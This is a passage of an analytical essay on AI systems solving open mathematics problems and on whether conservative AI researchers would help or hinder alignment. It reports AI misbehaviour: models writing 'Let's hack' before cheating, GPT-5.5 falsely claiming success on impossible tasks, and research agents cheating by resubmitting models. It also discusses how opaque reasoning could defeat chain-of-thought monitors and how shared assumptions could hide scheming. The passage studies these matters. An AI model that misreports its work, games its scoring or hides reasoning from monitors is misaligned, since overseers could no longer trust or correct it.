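3. It merges groups of nodes into single nodes and applies the same trick to the merged problem.

Each extra level of this recursion squares K, the number of nodes the method can handle, which doubles log K. It also divides the exponent per bit by about √2. Starting from 4 nodes, four levels therefore reach 4^16 nodes, which multiplies log K by 16 and divides the exponent by about 4, the square root of 16. So the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time. The factor log log n comes from a preliminary step that breaks formulas with many conditions into sparser ones.

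Anthropic's reference list includes several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the nineteenth century. Majdoddin's small-scale version of the method uses a related identity, which writes the product of two sums of eight squares as another sum of eight squares. This is a new method for a recognised problem, the third rung of the ladder of novelty, and it was built partly from old mathematics. It draws on much more distant work than the neighbouring papers that models tend to combine when asked for research ideas.

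The algorithm has no practical use. Anthropic's bound in terms of the number of conditions beats trying every assignment only above about 2^8,000 conditions, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. Majdoddin greatly improved Anthropic's figures, but also proved that algorithms of the same general design can't help with 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. These limits don't affect the refutation, because the hypothesis was about what happens as n grows without limit.

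### What the field did next

Theorists soon had a replacement in the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker premise that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that save a fixed power in the exponent, such as those that take 2^(n^0.99) or 2^(n^0.999) steps. The new algorithms are not nearly that fast. Brunner and colleagues proved that many of the old results still hold under this premise, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, one problem is to find a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. The hypothesis it replaced ruled out any algorithm for this problem whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^0.49, n^0.499, or any other power below one half.

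Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline about decades of research becoming "irrelevant". But some sharper results did lose their support, because the weaker premise is too coarse to account for logarithmic factors in an exponent. A few problems also became faster to solve in theory, including finding the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network.

Other problems did not benefit from the new algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems in which the chosen points must be connected to one another. The natural way to express this in logic is to record a "parent" for each point, which takes about 20 bits per point in a network of a million. The formula then has about n log n variables instead of n, which removes the algorithm's whole advantage. Fortnow adds that the refutation brings nothing new for the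 travelling salesman problem, for a similar reason, and that results which assumed the hypothesis may still be true.

In Kuhn's terms, this was an anomaly that nobody could set aside, and the field absorbed it within weeks. Theorists kept their questions, reductions and standard of proof, and replaced one premise with a weaker one that had been in the literature for 36 years. It was not a crisis like the one in Newton's theory, which astronomers could not have resolved by replacing one number.

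People also took up the method. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem, but write that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own.

Majdoddin went further, treating the signed sums as a general model of computation and asking what they can do for problems of a small, fixed size. With four nodes, the signed sums beat two standard families of methods if some recent results on matrix multiplication hold. Majdoddin also noticed that the algorithm refutes a second published conjecture, about satisfying as many conditions as possible. Neither company had mentioned this refutation. These new research questions are small steps onto the fourth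 rung. Claude models searched for and developed the proofs in Majdoddin's paper, but Majdoddin takes credit for the questions and for choosing among the directions the models proposed.

### Other open problems

The refutation was one of many results in a short period. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

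The results differ in what they did to people's expectations.

| Result in 2026 | What most researchers expected | Effect on that expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The hypothesis was true | Overturned it, along with the support for many other results |
| The exponent for matrix multiplication is 2.25 | Many expected 2 | Overturned it |
| An operator with no invariant subspace | No settled view | Answered an open question |
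| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | The two were different | Confirmed it |
| The Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | The hypothesis was true | Confirmed it |

Matrix multiplication is the nearest parallel to the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n takes 8 times as many steps. Researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent, and many believed it would eventually reach 2, so that doubling n would take only 4 times as many. In August 2026, Google DeepMind lowered it to just under 2.3712. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, or about 4.8 times as many steps, and proved in November that arithmetic circuits, which compute by steps such as addition and multiplication, can't do better.

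In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls wondering whether 2.25 was a "pretty" enough number to be the final answer for matrix multiplication. Gasarch expected either another improvement or a suspicious silence, and never considered that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. The expert had inherited a blind spot that didn't hold back an AI system.

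An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a linear way. If you spin a globe, each point on its axis stays on the axis and each point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces. In the invariant subspace problem, mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-defined lengths and angles, leaves some smaller, nonzero closed subspace invariant. They already knew of operators on Banach spaces, a broader class, that have no such subspace.

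On 2 December, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert space, found by an internal Claude model. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The result settles a famous question, but mathematicians had not built on the opposite answer the way complexity theorists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

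People had already asked all five questions, and mathematicians already agreed on what would count as an answer, so none of the results goes above the third rung by itself. Some may lead higher in time. Évariste Galois was working on an old question about which equations have solutions in a certain form, and the ideas in his answer grew into a new branch of algebra. It is too early to say whether any of the AI proofs contains such a concept, because a concept's importance often becomes clear only from what people later do with it, as Gangloff found with definitions in Mathlib.

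The available figures don't suggest that AI systems are especially good at refuting claims, even though a counterexample is easy to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported solutions or progress in October and found that only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, djbinder puts the share at a fifth for AI and a quarter for human mathematicians over the past decade.

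These systems found unusual methods, while agents in most evaluations of completed research stuck to standard ones. One reason is that these systems were stronger models. Another is that the textbook answers that earned full marks in some of those evaluations couldn't solve the problems these systems were given. Every standard method has usually failed on a famous open problem already, so any solution has to contain something that experts didn't try. The results are also heavily selected, since OpenAI's model made progress on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, and we hear little about the rest.

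Even here, the approach that experts didn't try is often a known tool used in an unexpected place. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. They also recombine known ideas from a much wider range than one person could cover.

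### Is a solved problem the same as progress?

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

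This resembles Wolf's complaint that models answer questions well but don't choose them. Mathematicians value a famous problem partly for the theories that people have to invent to solve it. If a machine supplies the answer and nobody learns a new way of thinking, the field has used up one of its best problems and gained less from it. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT labels human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

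Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, makes much of the opposing case in his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He has no doubt that if the right mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they could use them to do new things, some of them practical. When the Association for Human Mathematics complained that nobody had asked for this work, Aaronson imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had mailed him strange identities unrequested. However, Aaronson agrees with the medallists that human understanding should stay at the centre of mathematics.

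Understanding has often lagged behind proof in human work too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student checking an early manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. Fortnow's supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, but Fortnow had none until years later, while writing a different proof with a colleague.

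The 3-SAT result went through the same process in about a month, from the first AI papers to the elementary proof by Mazor and Pass. That is encouraging, but it was the most talked-about result in its field and attracted some of the best people. Hundreds of other AI proofs are still unread, and most won't get that much attention.

Predictions about what AI will do next have a poor record. Fortnow wrote in a 2022 article that AI was a long way from filling in the details of a human proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits to not having imagined that AI would be finding the proofs in less than five years. Fortnow still believes that the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own. If that is right, P versus NP would be a better test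 of whether AI can supply a new framework than anything solved so far.

### Learning rules that a search found

Machine learning has its own examples, though they have changed less. The clearest is DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. People normally design the rule that updates a reinforcement learning agent after a reward. The DiscoRL researchers instead used a second neural network to produce the rule. They trained many agents with it in a range of simulated environments, and used gradient descent to adjust the second network so that the agents received more reward.

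The agents made some predictions whose meaning nobody had defined in advance, so the search could determine what was useful to predict. On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, the resulting rule outperformed the rules people had designed, and it also worked well in environments not used in the search.

This is a new method, and arguably a step towards overturning an assumption, because what an agent should predict is among the field's basic design decisions. But people had set the limits of the search by choosing neural networks as the agents, gradient descent to train them and games to score them. DiscoRL's second network also learned from agents' results rather than from papers, so it is weak evidence of what a model trained on the literature would propose.

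AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, does start from language models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the better ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for complex matrices of this size in 56 years. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic then found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. Google also used some of AlphaEvolve's other programs in its data centres and in training Gemini.

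People do adopt methods that AI systems originate, but these are mostly better ways to do things they already wanted to do. Deep learning's main assumptions are still in place. One is that neural networks trained by gradient descent are the best way to build AI, and no test exists that could overturn this belief as quickly as a proof can overturn a mathematical one.

### Models that know only the past

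A more direct test would withhold a known scientific discovery from a model and check whether the model can make it independently. *The Industrialization of Research* suggests doing this with special relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy's argument that a language model couldn't have made Einstein's jump.

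The choice of cut-off year matters a great deal. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and by 1911 he had published it and used it to predict that gravity bends light. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski joined space and time into a single geometry. A model with a 1911 cut-off could be trained on all of this work. The jump that Zahavy considers hardest would already be in its training data, and it would have to supply only the curved geometry and the final equations. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would exclude this work, making the theory much harder to rediscover.

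Researchers have begun to build such models. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues (2025) at the universities of Zurich and Cologne developed Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models whose earliest cut-off is 1913. They trained each one from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) trained the 13-billion-parameter model talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Both datasets are small compared with the roughly 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models, about 450 times as many as each Ranke-4B model was trained on.

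Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. A library may list a 1960 reprint under the date of the first edition, and a Victorian text may include a modern editor's introduction. Talkie's developers found that their model knew some things about the Second World War despite their filters. In a test of whether a model can make a later discovery on its own, one paragraph about starlight bending near the Sun could spoil the result. The model could absorb that paragraph and still be unable to date the eclipse during which the bending was measured. Later knowledge can also get in when a modern model is used to teach the old one to hold a conversation.

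The early results are modest. Given a few example programs in its prompt, talkie could write some very simple ones in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its cut-off. In one case, given a function that encodes a message, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This generalises beyond the training text, but the tasks were elementary and the prompt supplied the new framework. The first reports on Ranke-4B and talkie do not describe either model rediscovering a scientific theory, though that may only be because the models are small and had little training text.

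A fairer test would include a control and many discoveries of different sizes. Researchers could train two models of equal size on equal amounts of text, one on text up to 1906 and the other on text up to 1930, and ask both to explain Mercury's orbit. If the later model couldn't reproduce general relativity even though its training text described it, we could conclude from the earlier model's failure only that both were too weak.

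Testing models on open problems avoids the leakage altogether. No text from before October 2026 contained a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the models that found one couldn't have remembered it, though they could still draw on everything else in a modern training set. But this works only where a proof or a measurement can settle the matter quickly, which is seldom possible for a new framework.

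## Would conservative AI researchers make AI safer or hold alignment research back?

Conservative AI researchers would probably make AI a little safer if they worked only on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. They would probably hold back the parts of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend) that nobody can yet measure. The same models are likely to do both kinds of work, so laboratories may not be able to gain the added safety without also holding back those parts of alignment research.

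### Familiar successors and readable reasoning

Researchers built many of today's safety methods for language models that reason in text before they act. If AI researchers keep to that design, those methods are more likely to work on the next models.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the safety method that depends most on a model's design. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while it works on a problem, and a monitor, usually another language model, reads it for signs of planned misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text is informative because of how the Transformer, the design nearly all leading models use, works. It computes each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. If a model has 100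 layers and each does one step of reasoning, a plan with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text about ten times.

People can usually understand the reasoning a model writes out, because models learned to write from human language. Models that were about to cheat on a task have often written that they would, with phrases like "Let's hack". But Korbak and colleagues think this text doesn't show everything. A model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and a harmful act that takes little thought may not appear in the text at all.

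OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors do far worse when they see only a model's actions and final answers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks to measure how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. Under this condition, models like GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019 and would reach an hour in a little over four years if the trend continued.

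Familiar designs are also easier to review. An engineer who has worked on Transformers for years can guess what might go wrong with a proposed change to one layer, but would have little relevant experience for reviewing a classifier made of chemical reactions.

Conservatism might also slow progress beyond existing human knowledge, which would give safety researchers more time. This benefit is less certain, because small improvements compound. A lab that makes training 2 per cent more efficient every week makes it 2.8 times as efficient in a year, even without any new framework. AI systems have also gone well beyond human knowledge in mathematics while working within the field's existing framework.

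### A small change could end readable reasoning

A model could stop reasoning in readable text without a change of paradigm. Korbak and colleagues warn about designs that do more of their reasoning internally, such as a looped Transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. In the example above, ten passes would allow 1,000 steps, so the whole plan could stay out of the text. A looped Transformer is at most a new method, the third rung of the ladder of novelty, and it is still a neural network trained by gradient descent.

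This may have happened already. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had given its Astra model a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) describes the reported architecture as a looped Transformer.

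Work that doesn't change the architecture can have the same effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express the loss in text prediction. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Developers have been lowering perplexity since the first language models, which makes it one of the most conservative kinds of capability research.

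The same study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

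So a conservative AI researcher wouldn't protect readable reasoning by habit, and might erode it by trying to improve a metric that the whole field tracks. A rule would protect it better. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report each leading model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of steps the model can perform without passing through readable text. Outsiders would verify the figures, and companies would also publish how they intend to trade performance against monitorability. Such a rule would apply to a looped model whether a person or an AI had designed it.

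### People could supply the new paradigm

Conservative AI researchers would offer little protection if somebody else found the next paradigm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that paradigm to be a learning algorithm closer to the brain's. He argues that the human cortex shows such an algorithm exists, although nobody yet knows how the cortex works. He expects people to find it, with language models helping only as a research tool, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He believes that the algorithm will reach superintelligence and that language models never will, though he doesn't defend the latter belief in the post.

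His other estimates make this more alarming. He thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research, and that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train the system. He also expects it to be much harder to align than a language model. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. If language models stall, the commenter argued, we have no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. Another replied that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and should cost about $30,000 in five years, so people can afford to try many alternatives.

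The comparison with PyTorch looks weaker now than it did in June 2025. Byrnes's post uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and AI played a large part in proving it the following year. But proving a conjecture someone else stated is different from realising that a field needs another kind of algorithm.

A search that doesn't depend on the literature, like the one that produced DiscoRL, could also find a new paradigm. But it would have to look beyond neural networks trained by gradient descent. That would take much more compute, and most of the algorithms it produced wouldn't work.

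If people or a search found the next paradigm, the conservatism of AI researchers would not have delayed it. If conservative agents had done most of the alignment research in the meantime, the resulting methods would fit the old systems.

### Which safety methods would carry over?

The more the new systems differed from current ones, the worse the old methods would fit. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share recent ancestors, such as the Transformer (2017) and training on human feedback (2022), and much older ones, such as the neural networks of the 1950s. The post argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. A system could therefore belong to a new paradigm and still be a fairly close relative of a language model.

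Safety methods rely on different parts of this ancestry.

| Safety method | What it relies on | Likely result in a system that isn't a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning in readable text | Stops working if the system reasons internally |
| Behavioural tests | Actions that people can observe | The tests still run, but may predict less about later behaviour |
| Tools that break a network's activity into meaningful parts | Only a few parts being active at a time | May carry over to other neural networks |
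| Training against known kinds of misbehaviour | A way to train chosen behaviour | The procedure carries over, but its effects may spread differently to new situations |
| Language models as monitors | A monitor that understands what it is watching | Helps until the new system is too far ahead |

The right-hand column is informed guesswork, since nobody has a powerful system of another kind to test.

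Conservatism could especially help with monitoring. If successors stay similar for a few more years, people will have better language models, and understand them better, by the time an unfamiliar system appears. But Byrnes doubts that anyone would use those models mainly for safety. He has since pointed out that people could already be working on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, yet perhaps a thousand times as much money and effort goes into making those agents more powerful. He sees no reason that would change if language models did the research.

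### Alignment research without a settled framework

The case against conservatism starts from the fact that alignment researchers often can't measure whether a change helped, while capability researchers usually can.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they judge results by a single measurement, such as a model's loss. In ordinary empirical science, they interpret experiments and test one another's interpretations, and they have a fairly good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is much poorer. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research, because people could test its predictions.

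Capability research benefits a lot from measurement. Some alignment research is measurable too, but some is conceptual, such as working out how an AI might go wrong before any has, or combining many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk.

A conservative agent should be most useful where the field already has a method and a way to score the result. Suppose an agent does such work ten times as fast as people but doesn't speed up other work. If such work makes up 90 per cent of capability research and 50 per cent of alignment research, capability research becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. The percentages are invented, but capability research would speed up more than alignment research whenever such work made up a larger share of it.

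Alignment research may not have its first paradigm yet. Kuhn described optics before Newton as a field where each writer had to rebuild the foundations because no school's view was generally accepted. A model trained on the literature of such a field has no single consensus to inherit. It will probably still favor the approaches with the most papers, which are likely to be the ones that are easy to test on current language models.

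Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop the worry in more detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping to study its successor. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the next agent and the cycle repeats. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this process could go badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

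They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as checking whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One is judging what a laboratory test implies about a more powerful model, since a developer can't safely check by giving a possibly dangerous system real power. Another is deciding which research directions to pursue and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, and inherited assumptions would do the most damage there.

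Bowkis and colleagues illustrate flawed judgement with the luminiferous ether, which physicists accepted for most of the nineteenth century because every other wave they knew of needed a medium. A model trained on their papers would have learned both the belief and the reason for it. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake put nobody in danger, but if an alignment researcher's mistake leads to the release of a dangerous system, there may be no chance to correct it.

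### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared assumptions are especially dangerous when people combine evidence. Suppose ten papers test whether a new model is scheming. If it isn't, every test gives a reassuring result. If it is, each test still has a one in three chance of giving one. Someone who starts out thinking scheming is 50% likely and treats the tests as independent will conclude, after ten reassuring results, that the chance of scheming is about 1 in 59,000.

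Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the theory is wrong, in which case every test would give a reassuring result whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring results is then about 1 in 11, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of this problem than human research, because the agents share parameters, training data and training processes. Human reviewers share biases too. Training agents on reviewers' approval makes the problem worse, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. If agents and reviewers learned a field from the same papers, neither is likely to notice when an assumption common to those papers is wrong.

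An inventive agent could supply an independent line of evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors unlike any a person would make and arguments that rest on concepts people can't follow. A conservative agent would probably produce fewer of both.

Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, though it cites failures in current models. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time when given impossible coding tasks. People can catch that sort of error fairly easily. For the reasons the paper gives, it is hard to tell whether subtler errors already go unnoticed.

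### Alignment as normal science

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate but thinks that a lot of alignment research is like normal science. Laboratories could automate the testable part first and then use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that, without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test, they can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts.

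*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives this view some support. It had agents work on ten common failures in small open-weight models. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods, reading one another's results as they worked. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. It could not copy a stronger model's answers or use test data, and it was disqualified if the trained model did significantly worse on tests of general ability.

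For each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80, 50 and 20 per cent of three gaps would score 43 per cent, but one that closed 80, 50 and 0 per cent would score zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods.

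| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67 |
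| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

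For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, including some from other model families, though all were language models. As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and scored the models' behaviour, which improved in nearly every comparison. Because Claude models designed the methods, approved the code and ran this check, their errors could be correlated in the way that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

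### Conservative agents and conservative people

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison wasn't equal. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had published a paper on at least one of the failures, spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. Because agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, they read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

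The agents were very conservative. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one 2023 paper in training the model on answers that don't flatter the user. On power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The study seems to be another version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, so it doesn't count as separate evidence of convergence.

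This conservatism did little obvious harm, and reading the literature may have helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4 per cent, though this compares only single runs. On two failures, the agents gave up the usual method once another worked better. Starting from a human idea made no difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, agents without assigned directions lost variety and did worse.

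People's ideas were not very different from the agents'. The best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' best method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. An LLM judge gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When Chen and colleagues had agents keep only methods that the judge rated novel enough, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the check with invented scenarios, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. LLM judges are poor at recognising novelty, so the scores are only a rough guide, but the experiment suggests that asking for unusual methods does little harm when a benchmark can filter out the bad ones.

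In the test closest to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

The study has limits. The best methods reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the check on general ability because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

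More importantly, people had already named the ten failures and built the benchmarks. One of the deception benchmarks counts a model as lying if it contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. An agent can spend months improving that score without asking whether the model really holds the belief it stated. Asking that question would be a step onto the fourth rung, and nothing in the study rewarded it. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to optimise for failures that lack a benchmark, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only in tasks lasting days.

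### Four combinations

AI researchers could be conservative in one field and inventive in the other, so there are four cases to compare.

| Capability research | Alignment research | If conservatism is mainly an asset | If conservatism is mainly a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Systems stay familiar, and existing safety methods improve along with them | Capabilities grow by small steps while the conceptual problems of alignment stay unsolved |
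| Conservative | Inventive | Safety research gains time, though people may struggle to check its new ideas | The best case, because new alignment ideas arrive before unfamiliar systems do |
| Inventive | Conservative | The worst case, because systems outgrow the methods built for them | The worst case, for the same reason |
| Inventive | Inventive | Risky, because people have to review unfamiliar systems and unfamiliar safety arguments together | Risky, but alignment research has a chance of keeping up |

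Both sides would prefer inventive alignment research and conservative capability research to the reverse. They disagree mainly about agents that are conservative in both, which is roughly what most studies of current agents have found. If nearly all the remaining alignment work resembles the ten failures, such agents could do it, with the added benefit that AI systems would stay familiar. If much of the work is conceptual, or if people are about to find a new paradigm, the agents would mostly be improving methods for systems that matter less and less.

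Agents may not stay conservative in both capability and alignment research. Developers can reward measurable results, and capability research has more of them. Training agents to find unusual ideas would therefore probably work first in capability research. Agents would then become more inventive there while remaining conservative in alignment research, which is the combination both sides fear.

### Could inventiveness be confined to alignment research?

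A developer probably can't train a model to be inventive about alignment and conventional about everything else. Alignment and capabilities research use the same skills and often the same discoveries. A better theory of how networks generalise would help people predict misbehaviour and train stronger models. Carlsmith makes a similar point about evaluation, since in both fields laboratories need ways to check work that people can't easily judge.

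A developer has more control over how it uses a model. Chen and colleagues got more unusual research from agents by keeping only novel methods, without changing the underlying model. A laboratory could apply that filter only to its alignment projects. It could also give its alignment agents separate starting points and a budget for ideas that look unpromising, while restricting its capability agents to designs whose reasoning people can read.

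These would be decisions by one laboratory, and a competitor could immediately apply the same filter to capability research. Inventiveness would then go wherever developers spent their money, which Byrnes's rough ratio of a thousand to one suggests would mostly be capability research. An agreement about designs, such as limits on opaque serial depth, would be easier to verify than one about how inventive agents may be.

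Within alignment research, inventive agents would be safest working on ideas that people can test. A laboratory could ask them for new ways to detect misbehaviour, then try each one on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Reviewers could see whether a method worked on these models without understanding how the agent came up with it. They would still have to judge whether deliberately trained misbehaviour resembles misbehaviour that arises by itself.
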